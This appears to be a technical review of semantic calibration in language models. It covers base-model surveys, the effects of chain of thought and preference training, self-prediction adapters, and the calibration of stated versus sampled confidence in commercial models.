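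The distinguisher has to be small, and it has to compute the model's top class and confidence from the question. This requirement is close to the condition in the self-prediction conjecture, although Cao and Vempala start from different assumptions. Their guarantee weakens as answers get longer, because the bound on the model's running time grows exponentially with $k$, even though the required model size grows only polynomially. Like the multicalibration result, the theorem assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss for each model size.

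## Base models compared across mathematics, trivia and hard factual questions

The theory predicts that base models will be semantically calibrated on many kinds of question if they answer without a chain of thought. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this in over 650 evaluations, each pairing one model with one set of questions and one style of answer. Nearly all the models come from four open-weight families: Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama, and Mistral's own models. (The paper's text has "Gemini", Google's commercial line, but its list of models includes only Gemma.) The models range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and include both base and post-trained versions.

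The survey is observational. Its models differ in size, age and training text, so it can show how common calibration is but not which feature of training produces it. The list has 28 base models, so their direct answers on the four question sets account for at most 224 of the evaluations. These evaluations are far from independent, because 15 of the 28 models are Qwen models, and models from one developer probably share much of their training text.

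### The four question sets

| Set | Questions | How B compares two short answers |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School word problems, such as what someone earns for 50 minutes of babysitting at $12 an hour | Standardises the notation, then compares numbers |
| OpenMathInstruct-2 | Mostly competition-level problems, generated from an older set called MATH; about 16% derive from GSM8K | Standardises the notation, then compares numbers or expressions |
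| TriviaQA | General-knowledge trivia | Asks the Qwen judge whether they agree |
| SimpleQA | Factual questions selected to be hard for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o | Asks the Qwen judge whether they agree |

All four sets are open-ended, with a very large number of possible answers, so a model that guesses at random is almost never right. On a multiple-choice question with four options, it would be right a quarter of the time.

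The two versions of $B$ also handle non-answers differently. When a model's answer to a mathematics question contains no number, the Qwen model that extracts answers is instructed to return the sentence unchanged. Two differently worded refusals then fall into separate classes, which can lower the measured confidence. On trivia questions, the judge can still put such refusals in the same class.

Unlike the other three sets, SimpleQA consists of questions chosen because other models got them wrong, and this kind of selection can break calibration. Base models still stayed close to the diagonal on SimpleQA, possibly because its questions are visibly obscure, so a model can detect that they are hard and spread its probability across more answers. Ordinary-looking questions selected in the same way would be a harder test of the theory.

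### Results without a chain of thought

Nearly all the reliability diagrams for base models that answered in a word or a sentence lie close to the diagonal on all four question sets, and the style of answer made little difference. The abstract of the ICLR 2026 version keeps this claim but changes "open-domain" questions to "various open-ended" ones, which is more accurate because half of the survey is mathematics.

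On OpenMathInstruct-2, the smECE (the calibration error printed on each diagram) was between 0.017 and 0.031 for the Qwen3 base models with 0.6, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Mistral Small (24 billion parameters) had 0.026 for short answers and 0.037 for sentences, and Mixtral 8x7B had 0.019 and 0.043. For comparison, the post-trained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had 0.941 for short answers.

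Errors of 0.02 to 0.04 are near the limit of what 50 answers per question can measure, since sampling error alone can give a perfectly calibrated model a smECE of about 0.04. The differences among these base models are therefore too small to support a ranking.

At least one model was an exception. Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest in the survey, had a high calibration error when it answered GSM8K questions in sentences. The survey includes two other base models with a billion parameters or fewer, Qwen3-0.6B and Gemma 3 1B. Nakkiran and colleagues describe models of this size as remarkably well calibrated overall.

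### Model size

Developers often don't publish how much data and computation they used, so Nakkiran and colleagues took accuracy as a stand-in for scale. They plotted calibration error against accuracy for the base models without a chain of thought and found no correlation on any of the four sets. A small model that gets few capitals right can spread its 50 answers over many cities, so its low confidence matches its low accuracy. A larger model is right more often, but it is also more confident, so its calibration error may be no lower.

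Earlier multiple-choice studies found the opposite. Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models from a single developer were better calibrated than smaller ones. The difference in format may explain some of the disagreement. To answer a multiple-choice question, a model must match each letter to its option, a step that semantic confidence doesn't depend on. A small model may do this badly even if it has sensible probabilities for the answers themselves.

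If a larger model reduced the true error from 0.015 to 0.005, sampling error could hide the improvement. The survey is good evidence against a large benefit from size in this setting, but it can't rule out a small one.

### Why equal errors can mean different things

Comparing calibration on trivia with calibration on mathematics is harder, because the largest possible error depends on accuracy. A model that is always certain has a calibration error of 1 − accuracy, and no model that is overconfident throughout can do worse. Overconfidence can therefore produce an error of up to 0.9 at 10% accuracy, but only 0.05 at 95% accuracy. Underconfidence is more limited when accuracy is low. The largest class always has at least one of the 50 answers, so average confidence can't fall below 0.02. A model can therefore be underconfident by at most 0.08 on average at 10% accuracy, and by at most 0.93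 at 95% accuracy.

The following invented results all have the same calibration error.

| Set | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Signed gap | Calibration error | Largest possible overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy trivia | 95% | 0.99 | +0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Hard facts | 10% | 0.14 | +0.04 | 0.04 | 0.90 |
| Mathematics | 50% | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.50 |

On easy trivia, the model's confidence implies one wrong answer in 100, but it gives five, which is almost as overconfident as it could be at that accuracy. On hard factual questions, its confidence implies 86 wrong answers in 100 and it gives 90, a difference that would rarely change a user's decision. On mathematics, the model is overconfident on some questions and underconfident on others, and these errors cancel in the average.

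Reporting the accuracy next to each error is simpler than dividing the error by its largest possible value, and it keeps all the information. Division would give 0.8 for easy trivia and 0.04 for hard facts, but it would not make the sets comparable, because the ratio becomes unstable as accuracy approaches 100%, where a tiny error can be most of the maximum.

Calibration error also depends on how often a model's confidence falls in the range where it is miscalibrated. Suppose a model's accuracy is 10 percentage points below its confidence when that confidence is between 0.4 and 0.6, and matches it elsewhere. If 10% of the trivia questions and 60% of the mathematics questions fall in that range, the calibration error is 0.01 on trivia and 0.06 on mathematics. Despite this difference, the model's reliability curve is the same for both sets, so a given confidence is equally trustworthy on either.

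This problem affects the interpretation of a result in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, by Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026). They measured the probabilities that base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models gave to answer letters. Calibration error was much higher on a multiple-choice version of GSM8K and on GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions, than on MMLU. They conclude that token probabilities become unreliable when a question needs several steps of reasoning. But many of the instruction-tuned models put nearly all their probability on one letter, so their calibration error was close to 1 − accuracy and would have risen on any harder set, whether or not it required reasoning. Separating the effect of reasoning from that of difficulty would require question sets on which the models are about equally accurate.

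Müller and colleagues warn that when confidences fall within a narrow range, ECE mostly reflects overall accuracy. It can even be low if that range is near the average accuracy, although the confidences then give almost no information about which answers are right. They therefore publish calibration plots alongside every ECE.

On very hard questions, the largest share of samples also tends to overestimate the model's confidence. Suppose a model has 100 equally likely answers to each question, so its true confidence is 0.01. Among 50 samples, some answer will usually appear two or three times by chance, and the measured confidence averages about 0.06. If the model is calibrated, the most frequent answer is still right only 1% of the time, so the model looks overconfident by about 5 percentage points. On easy questions, the bias nearly disappears.

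### What to report

A fair comparison needs the accuracy, the mean confidence, the signed gap between them, the distribution of confidences, and the reliability curve for each question set and answer style. The sign of the gap shows whether the model is overconfident or underconfident on average, which a calibration error can't show. The distribution shows which parts of the curve are based on enough questions to interpret, and whether the confidences vary at all.

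Each diagram by Nakkiran and colleagues contains most of this information in a curve, a histogram and a cross for the two averages. Their summary across models also includes the average overconfidence. The box plots of calibration error are the easiest part of the survey to quote, but they are not enough on their own to rank trivia against mathematics.

A more direct comparison would take questions with similar confidences, say between 0.6 and 0.7, from both sets and compare the accuracies. The sets would still differ in $B$, but one could reduce that difference by running the judge on the mathematical answers too and having people check a sample of the groupings from each set. If accuracy in that range were then 65% on trivia and 55% on mathematics, the model would be better calibrated on trivia there, regardless of the errors over the full sets.

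### Coverage and contamination

The four datasets are a small sample of what people ask language models, and two of them cover mathematics. Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge that other datasets might behave differently. All their prompts contained five worked examples, so the results don't show how base models behave without examples. The newest base models in the survey date from 2025. The survey includes no base versions of closed commercial models, whose developers don't normally release them.

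The developers of most of these models don't disclose their training data, so it may have included some test questions and answers. GSM8K and TriviaQA had been public for years when the newer models were trained. OpenMathInstruct-2 is a particular concern because its makers published it as training data.

Contamination of this kind could make a model look well calibrated without testing its calibration on unfamiliar questions. A model that has memorised an answer gives it nearly every time and is right, so its confidence and accuracy are both near 1. Memorised questions should also leave a cluster of right answers near a confidence of 1 in the histogram. A good curve at confidences of 0.3 or 0.6 is harder to explain by memorisation, because a model that had fully memorised those answers would give them nearly every time. Questions written after a model's training data were collected would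 provide a cleaner test.

### Related tests from 2026

The closest studies from 2026 differ from the survey in important ways. Wang and colleagues also assess calibration on classes of answers with the same meaning, but they study how to estimate confidence from a limited number of samples. Müller and colleagues included base models in their test of answer letters but not in their test of agreement between long answers because, they report, base models did not understand the latter task well enough.

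In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared base and post-trained versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 on TriviaQA and found the base version better calibrated in all three families. This agrees with the survey and extends it to OLMo 2. However, they measured confidence as the average probability of an answer's tokens, without grouping answers by meaning.

In another experiment, post-trained models wrote answers to five sets of questions, and the base model's average token probability for each answer served as the confidence. The table gives the resulting ECE.

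| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | SQuAD | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

These figures don't contradict the survey, because the base model scores another model's wording, and the score leaves out the probabilities of paraphrases. They do show that a good result on TriviaQA doesn't guarantee one on other factual questions, even with the same models and measure.

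Accuracy may account for some of the difference in calibration between question sets, because a model that is right less often can be more overconfident. On SQuAD, the post-trained Qwen model's token probabilities had an ECE of 0.60. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, as Tan and colleagues' diagrams suggest post-trained models were on TriviaQA, its accuracy on SQuAD was at most 40%.

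In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma 2 2B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on two sets of multiple-choice questions translated into other languages. They computed the probability each model gave to each option and rescaled these probabilities to sum to 1. The figures are averages over languages.

| Base model | GlobalMMLU (42 languages, 4 options): accuracy | ECE | MMLU-ProX (29 languages, up to 10 options): accuracy | ECE |
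|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 33% | 0.051 | 14% | 0.040 |
| Mistral 7B | 35% | 0.041 | 24% | 0.150 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43% | 0.023 | 19% | 0.143 |

The low calibration errors on GlobalMMLU are encouraging, but the models' accuracy was not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A model can be calibrated without knowing anything about the question if it spreads its probability evenly over the options. The same caution applies to Gemma on MMLU-ProX, where it had the lowest calibration error of the three models but also the lowest accuracy, only slightly above the 10% expected from guessing among ten options. Mistral and Llama had much larger errors on MMLU-ProX, so good calibration on one translated set did not guarantee it on the other.

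Repeating the survey's measurement on OLMo 2 would address several of these gaps, because the model's developers publish its training text. Researchers could search that text for each test question, draw 50 answers per question from the base model, and compare calibration on the questions they find with calibration on the rest.

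## Experiments on response style, post-training and self-prediction

The survey cannot show what makes a base model calibrated, so Nakkiran and colleagues also ran three narrower comparisons. They had the same base models answer the same problems in different styles, followed a single model through two stages of post-training, and measured how well base models can predict their own answers to compare this with their calibration.

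### One model, three styles of answer

The comparison of response styles uses the two mathematics sets and keeps the model, questions and temperature the same. In one of the prompt's worked examples, a babysitter earns 12 dollars an hour and works for 50 minutes. The short answer is just "10", the sentence answer states what she earned, and the chain-of-thought answer first works out her pay per minute.

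The table gives the smECE of three Qwen3 base models on OpenMathInstruct-2.

| Base model | Short answer | Sentence | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.230 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.203 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.202 |

Without reasoning, the calibration errors are about as small as 50 samples can measure. With reasoning, they are roughly ten times as large, and the base models are underconfident on both mathematics sets. If a model is underconfident at every confidence level, smECE equals its average accuracy minus its average confidence, so these three were right 20 to 23 percentage points more often than their confidence implied.

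The same models are calibrated on the same problems when they answer immediately, so mathematics itself does not cause the underconfidence. Sampling error does not cause it either, because sampling error biases confidence upward, which would hide underconfidence.

### How a 60% plurality can be right almost every time

Suppose a problem takes ten steps, the model gets each step right 95% of the time, and any error makes the final answer wrong. The probability that one chain of thought reaches the right answer is then $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$. Errors at different steps lead to different wrong numbers, so suppose the other 40% of chains divide evenly among four wrong answers, with 10% each. In a vote among 50 chains, a wrong answer would tie or beat the right answer on fewer than one problem in 100,000.

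A calibrated model with the same confidence would behave very differently over 100 problems.

| | Calibrated model | Model with random slips |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the largest class on each problem | 60% | 60% |
| Problems where the largest class is right | 60 | 100 |
| Confidence minus accuracy | 0 | −40 points |

Most of the calibrated model's votes go to a single wrong answer on 40 of the 100 problems. This never happens with the other model, because its wrong answers vary from chain to chain.

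The model's accuracy is perfect, but its confidence is too low. This matters when people use the confidence to make decisions. For example, a user who rejects every answer with a confidence below 0.8 would discard 100 correct answers.

The fault also raises the training loss. Suppose the largest class is right on 98 of the 100 problems instead of all of them. Raising its probability from 0.60 to 0.98 would lower the loss by 0.49 nats on each of the 98 and raise it by 3.0 nats on each of the other two, a net reduction of 0.42 nats per problem. Training should remove an error that large, unless the model cannot predict where the other chains would end while it is writing one.

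Nakkiran and colleagues describe this pattern on GSM8K, where the most common answer was almost always right but made up well under 100% of the samples. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, notes that voting can recover the right answer even when only 30% of chains reach it, provided that the wrong answers are diverse. Such a model would have a confidence of 0.3 and an accuracy near 100%.

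More reliable steps reduce the gap. If each of the ten steps were right 99.5% of the time, 95% of chains would reach the right answer. Among the underconfident configurations in the survey, calibration error tended to fall as accuracy approached 100%, though Nakkiran and colleagues are unsure whether this pattern is robust.

Some of the underconfidence could also come from chains that never finish. Mistral-7B has no chain-of-thought result on OpenMathInstruct-2 because it kept writing until it ran out of context. If 10% of a model's chains end without a readable answer and each counts as a separate class, an answer reached by 95% of the finished chains has a share of only 86% of all chains. It would help to know how many of the 50 answers per question were unreadable.

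### Mistral-7B before and after post-training

The post-training comparison uses a base model, Mistral-7B-v0.1, and two models trained from it. Supervised fine-tuning on example conversations produced zephyr-7b-sft-full. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of replies in which one is marked as better, then turned that model into zephyr-7b-dpo-full. The DPO model was badly miscalibrated, while the other two were much closer to calibrated.

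This fits the theory, because the base and supervised models were trained with cross-entropy and the DPO model's last stage was not. Suppose a model has narrowed a kind of question down to two answers, and its favourite is right 60% of the time. If it gives the favourite a probability $q$, its expected cross-entropy loss is

$$-0.6\log q - 0.4\log(1-q),$$

which is lowest at $q = 0.6$. Reinforcement learning that gives one point for each right answer instead maximises $0.6q + 0.4(1-q)$, which is highest at $q = 1$. Moving from 0.6 to 1 raises the accuracy of a single answer from 52% to 60%, so the model does improve at the task. But it is now certain of answers that are right 60% of the time. (Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, which limits this effect.)

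DPO does not use a score for each answer, but it can also concentrate probability. Let $\pi_0$ be the model before DPO and $\pi$ the model being trained. For a preferred reply $y^+$ and a rejected reply $y^-$, the loss is

$$\log\big(1 + e^{-h}\big), \qquad h = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi(y^-)} - \log\frac{\pi_0(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^-)}\right].$$

The bracket is the change in the log odds between the two replies, and $\beta$ is a setting, often about 0.1. If 70% of raters prefer reply A to reply B, the expected loss is lowest at $h = \log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the log odds must change by 8.5, which multiplies the odds by about 4,800. If the two replies started out equally likely, A ends up with 99.98% of their combined probability. So $h$ matches the raters' 70%, but the model's probabilities of writing the two replies do not. If each pair has only one rating, the loss keeps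 falling as $h$ grows and has no minimum.

The comparison still covers only one model lineage, and the DPO model had more training than the supervised one, on different data. A fairer control would train the supervised model for the same number of extra steps on the preferred replies alone. The survey also includes supervised and DPO versions of Nous-Hermes-2, built on Mixtral 8x7B, which could allow a second comparison.

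### Independent studies of post-training

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) comes closer to the missing control. It fine-tunes one model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on the same data separately with supervised examples, DPO, and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. Qwen3's developers had already finished its training with GRPO, and supervised fine-tuning afterwards restored its calibration. The training data include tasks in which the model evaluates its own answers, which suggests that the confidence measure is closer to P(True) than to agreement among samples.

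After further GRPO, the model's calibration gap shrank, but only because its accuracy rose. Its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.809. After DPO, the AUROC fell to 0.785.

Xiao, Hou and colleagues, in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), measured confidence on multiple-choice questions and found poor calibration across models and preference-training methods. They attribute it to preference collapse, in which the model comes to favour some replies so strongly that it almost ignores the alternatives. The 70% example above shows how DPO can cause this. In their account, the collapse carries over from preferences between replies to the choice between lettered options.

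*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) follows a Mistral lineage and Tülu 3, a series built on Llama 3.1 8B. Tülu 3 went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with an automatic checker. Confidence depends on how concentrated the distribution over the answer's first token is and how far the most likely token is ahead of the next. The distribution became more concentrated at each stage, and the number of confident errors grew by a factor of up to 13.7.

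That result is weaker evidence about calibration than it appears from the 13.7 figure. A model might give 100 confident answers before training, 10 of them wrong, and 1,000 afterwards, 100 of them wrong. It would then make ten times as many confident errors, but its confident answers would be right just as often. The first token is also a poor guide to meaning when the model answers in sentences.

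Supervised fine-tuning can harm calibration too. Using the probabilities of multiple-choice options, Huang and colleagues found that fine-tuning could leave models miscalibrated across languages because accuracy improved little or not at all. This is consistent with the theory, since cross-entropy encourages a model to be calibrated on its training text, and examples in one language may raise its confidence in another without adding any knowledge there.

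The preprint abstract of the main paper, by Nakkiran and colleagues, says that "RL instruction-tuning" breaks calibration, and Apple's page for the paper still carried that wording in May 2026. The ICLR abstract says "instruction-tuning procedures" instead. Neither abstract explains the change, but the most likely reason is that the old wording was too narrow. The most controlled experiment uses DPO, which learns from a fixed set of comparisons and which many researchers do not count as reinforcement learning. Most of the post-trained models in the survey were also trained with a mixture of methods. But the new wording is too broad, because it also covers supervised fine-tuning, which did little damage to Mistral-7B's calibration. The theory distinguishes training with a loss that is lowest when the model gives the true probabilities from training without such a loss.

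### Reasoning after post-training

Across the survey, post-trained models were mostly overconfident. With a chain of thought, they were overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 but underconfident on GSM8K, perhaps because the problems differ in difficulty. On school problems, a model's most common answer is nearly always right, so the model can hardly be overconfident, and any disagreement among its chains makes it underconfident. On competition problems, the most common answer is wrong more often, so the same level of agreement can make the model overconfident.

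The post-trained Qwen3 models had these errors on OpenMathInstruct-2.

| Post-trained model | Short answer | Sentence | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.941 | 0.490 | 0.099 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.947 | 0.507 | 0.126 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.951 | 0.504 | 0.154 |

The errors for short answers are suspiciously large. An overconfident model can have an error of 0.95 only if it is right at most 5% of the time. By default, these models begin their replies with a short marker that starts the reasoning, and the filter for overlong answers checks only the text before the first line break. Some recorded answers may therefore be just formatting.

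The last column does not have this problem, and it complicates the claim that post-training breaks calibration. With a chain of thought, all three post-trained models had a lower error than their base versions. The base models were underconfident, and post-training seems to have made them overconfident, but by a smaller margin.

Reasoning can also improve the calibration of a model that starts out overconfident. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images. It measured confidence by the probability of the generated sequence and by the agreement among sampled answers. The agreement measure is close to semantic confidence. The table gives the ECE of the post-trained Gemma 3 4B.

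| Dataset | Sequence probability: direct | With reasoning | Agreement: direct | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 0.301 | 0.161 | 0.313 | 0.161 |
| OK-VQA | 0.349 | 0.410 | 0.450 | 0.352 |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision | 0.581 | 0.682 | 0.752 | 0.542 |
| MathVista | 0.397 | 0.513 | 0.521 | 0.268 |

Reasoning made sequence probability less well calibrated on three of the four datasets but improved the calibration of agreement on all four. Agreement also improved in all 16 model-dataset pairs that had a version without reasoning. Whether reasoning appears to harm or help calibration therefore depends on which of the two measures is reported.

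This is compatible with the results for base models. If reasoning spreads out a model's answers and raises its accuracy, both changes lower its confidence relative to its accuracy. A calibrated base model then becomes underconfident, while an overconfident post-trained model becomes better calibrated.

The random slips in the ten-step example may be less typical of models trained to reason. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) tests a model at two sizes, with and without a reasoning chain, on five benchmarks and 74,944 samples, again measuring confidence as agreement among samples. With reasoning, the wrong answers agreed with one another more. If a model misreads a problem the same way every time, it will keep giving the same wrong number, and neither a vote nor its semantic confidence will reveal the mistake.

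It is less clear how much this harms voting. Increasing the number of samples from one to eight appeared to raise accuracy three times as much without reasoning as with it, but a replacement measure gave only weak support (p = 0.10), and the study does not claim a measurable penalty. The study also tested seven ways of weighting votes by confidence on eight models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations beat a plain majority vote after correction for multiple testing.

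*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) measures a different kind of confidence, which models state in words. Most of the confidences stated by the reasoning models it tested were between 90% and 100%. On easier datasets such as MMLU, high accuracy hid the overconfidence, so good calibration there is weak evidence of good calibration on harder questions.

### Adapters that predict a model's own answers

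According to the theory, reasoning affects calibration through self-prediction. A base model should be calibrated if it can easily learn to predict, before it writes anything, how its answers will divide among the classes. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this on GSM8K with five Qwen2.5 base models of 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, each with three answer styles, for 15 cases in total.

For each case, they trained a LoRA adapter on the model's own sampled answers, right or wrong, to output the class, such as "72", directly from the question. For chains of thought, the adapter has to skip the reasoning and predict where it would have ended. (Kadavath and colleagues built a similar training set from a model's samples, but theirs taught the model to predict whether it would be right, so it needed reference answers.)

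The adapters had rank 8. An adapter leaves the original weights unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix. For a 4,000 × 4,000 weight matrix, one thin matrix has 8 columns and the other has 8 rows, so together they hold 64,000 numbers, compared with 16 million in the full matrix. If such a small addition can learn the prediction, the model probably already has most of the information it needs.

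The researchers tested the adapters on 2,000 held-out questions. The score is the KL divergence, here called the KL gap, between the model's distribution over classes and the adapter's prediction:

$$\text{KL gap} = \text{adapter's log loss on the model's answers} - \text{semantic entropy of the model}.$$

Suppose a model answers 72 with probability 0.6, 68 with 0.3 and 70 with 0.1. Its semantic entropy is 0.90 nats, which is the lowest loss that any predictor of its answers can achieve. An adapter that predicts 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.94 and a gap of 0.04. One that assigns equal probability to 50 numbers, including these three, has a loss of 3.91 and a gap of 3.01. Because the gap is the loss minus the entropy, a model whose answers vary widely can still have a gap of zero if the adapter predicts their distribution.

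The cases with a small KL gap also had a small calibration error, as the theory predicts. Six of the 15 had a large gap and a large error: all five chain-of-thought cases, and the 0.5-billion-parameter model when it answered in sentences.

That small model was miscalibrated even though it answers in one sentence, so reasoning text cannot be the only cause of miscalibration. The model could have been identified as an exception from its large KL gap, without any reference answers.

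### Other explanations for the correlation

The 15 cases are much weaker evidence than 15 independent experiments. All the models come from one family, each appears three times, and all the questions come from one set. The points also form two clusters that are far apart, which would produce a strong correlation even if the KL gap and the calibration error were unrelated within each cluster. Without the chain-of-thought cases, ten points remain, and one of them provides most of the support for the theory.

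A fault in sorting sentences into classes, unrelated to self-prediction, may explain both the small model's large KL gap and its large calibration error. If some of its sentences contain no number, each wording becomes its own class, which lowers the measured confidence and is hard for an adapter to predict. Reading a few hundred of the model's sentences would show how often this happens.

Apart from the difference in predictability, chain-of-thought answers are many times longer than direct ones and more often right, and some may never finish. Length alone can distort other measures of confidence. Some methods use the token probabilities within reasoning chains to filter out doubtful chains. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) found that much of what this filtering detected was the length of the chain, since shorter chains are more often correct. Semantic confidence does not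 use those probabilities, but a longer chain offers more chances for a random error.

The response styles also differ in accuracy. A model that reasons is so accurate on GSM8K that it has almost no room for overconfidence. Comparing styles on problems where they are about equally accurate would remove this difference.

A stronger test would separate reasoning from predictability by asking for a chain of thought on problems so easy that the model can predict its answer at once, such as 12 + 5. If the theory is right, the model should stay calibrated despite the extra text, and the KL gap should be small. The same test could use longer and longer problems and measure the gap at each length. If calibration error rose with length while the gap stayed small, length would explain the error better than predictability.

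The adapters could also be used to test the role of the training loss. A DPO model that gives the same answer almost every time should be easy to predict, so its KL gap could be small while its calibration error is large. Nakkiran and colleagues trained adapters only on base models. Repeating the experiment on the three Mistral models would show whether the DPO version can predict its own answers but is still miscalibrated, as the theory permits, or whether preference training also makes its answers harder to predict.

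## Commercial models and comparison with stated confidence

The best results so far come from open base models, but most people use commercial services such as ChatGPT and Claude, which run post-trained models. Many services also hide token probabilities or return them only for the few most likely tokens, so outside researchers have to estimate semantic confidence by asking the same question many times.

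A user normally asks a commercial model a question once and sees one answer, which may not be the answer the model gives most often. The only confidence the user sees is what the model states, so it matters how stated confidence compares with confidence estimated from repeated samples.

### The SimpleQA test of 2024

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, OpenAI's benchmark of 4,326 deliberately hard factual questions. The paper also compared both kinds of confidence with accuracy.

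The paper tested stated confidence by asking GPT-4o, o1-preview and their smaller "mini" versions for a best guess and a percentage. Accuracy rose with the percentage but stayed well below it, so the models consistently overstated their confidence. The paper tested sampled confidence by asking each question 100 times at temperature 1, grouping identical strings, and comparing the share of the most common answer with how often it was right. Accuracy again rose with the share, and for o1-preview the two were roughly equal. The larger model of each pair was better calibrated on both tests, but the paper only plots these results and gives no calibration errors, so it is hard to judge how much better.

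The o1-preview result is also weaker than it looks, because string matching lowers the measured confidence whenever the model varies its phrasing, which can hide overconfidence. For example, string matching counts "October 23, 2018" and "23 October 2018" as different answers, and about a third of SimpleQA's reference answers are dates.

Stated confidence was poorly calibrated on harder questions. In April 2025, the data company Scale AI measured its calibration on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions from many disciplines, and compared it with a baseline that replaces each stated confidence with a random number from 0 to 100. OpenAI's o1 had a calibration error of 83%, compared with 45% for random numbers. The newer o3 had an error of 34%, compared with 36% for random numbers, which was not a significant improvement.

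### Five commercial models in 2026

Wang and colleagues' estimators, Sem1 and Sem2, differ in whether they use the same samples to choose the top class and to measure its share. The group published a much larger comparison in May 2026. They drew 50 answers per question from each of five commercial models on SimpleQA, HLE and PopQA, and grouped the answers by meaning instead of exact wording. A model's stated confidence on a question was the average of the percentages it stated in its 50 answers.

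The models tested were gpt-5.4, claude-opus-4.6, gemini-3.1-flash-lite-preview, grok-4.20-0309 in non-reasoning mode, and mistral-large-latest. By October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had all released newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so the results describe an earlier generation. They also aren't a fair comparison of the companies, since the Gemini model is a lightweight one and Grok ran without reasoning. The label "mistral-large-latest" refers to different versions over time, so it doesn't identify a particular model.

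The table gives the ECE with ten bins. The last column applies Scale AI's baseline to these results. If a model has accuracy $a$ and its confidences are random, the expected ECE is about $\tfrac{1}{2}[a^2 + (1-a)^2]$.

| Set | Model | Accuracy | Stated | Sem1 | Sem2 | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | GPT-5.4 | 34% | 0.515 | 0.198 | 0.179 | 0.28 |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 48% | 0.203 | 0.353 | 0.345 | 0.25 |
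| | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 61% | 0.377 | 0.181 | 0.172 | 0.26 |
| | Grok 4.20 | 23% | 0.606 | 0.365 | 0.349 | 0.32 |
| | Mistral Large | 26% | 0.602 | 0.522 | 0.512 | 0.31 |
| HLE | GPT-5.4 | 10% | 0.680 | 0.470 | 0.452 | 0.41 |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 0.456 | 0.457 | 0.440 | 0.34 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 15% | 0.792 | 0.536 | 0.523 | 0.37 |
| | Grok 4.20 | 7% | 0.732 | 0.598 | 0.584 | 0.44 |
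| | Mistral Large | 5% | 0.814 | 0.687 | 0.675 | 0.45 |
| PopQA | GPT-5.4 | 40% | 0.376 | 0.272 | 0.261 | 0.26 |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 51% | 0.277 | 0.397 | 0.389 | 0.25 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 51% | 0.459 | 0.313 | 0.307 | 0.25 |
| | Grok 4.20 | 41% | 0.431 | 0.313 | 0.302 | 0.26 |
| | Mistral Large | 39% | 0.472 | 0.480 | 0.474 | 0.26 |

Sem2 had the lowest error of the three measures in 12 of the 15 rows. With all models pooled, its error was 0.311 on SimpleQA, 0.542 on HLE and 0.334 on PopQA, compared with 0.458, 0.690 and 0.382 for stated confidence. Stated confidence had a lower error than Sem2 for Claude on SimpleQA and PopQA, by more than 0.1 each time, and for Mistral on PopQA, by only about 0.001.

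Sampling is better calibrated than stated confidence in this comparison, but still poorly calibrated. It is clearly better than random numbers in only two rows, for GPT-5.4 and Gemini on SimpleQA, and stated confidence is clearly better in only one, for Claude on SimpleQA. On HLE, both measures are worse than random for every model. Random numbers have an advantage on hard questions because they average only 50%, and agreement between samples might still separate right answers from wrong ones, which random numbers can't do. But a user who reads 70% agreement on an HLE question as a 70% chance of being right will be far too confident.

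Agreement also didn't fall much as the questions got harder. GPT-5.4 was right on 34% of SimpleQA and 10% of HLE. If it was overconfident at every confidence level, its average Sem1 confidence is its accuracy plus its Sem1 error, or 0.53 on SimpleQA and 0.57 on HLE. Its answers would then agree with one another at least as much on HLE as on SimpleQA.

### Why Claude was an exception

Wang and colleagues attribute the exceptions to high agreement combined with low accuracy. On SimpleQA, Claude's average Sem1 confidence was 0.835, but it answered only 48% of the questions correctly. Its stated confidence happened to be lower and therefore closer to its accuracy.

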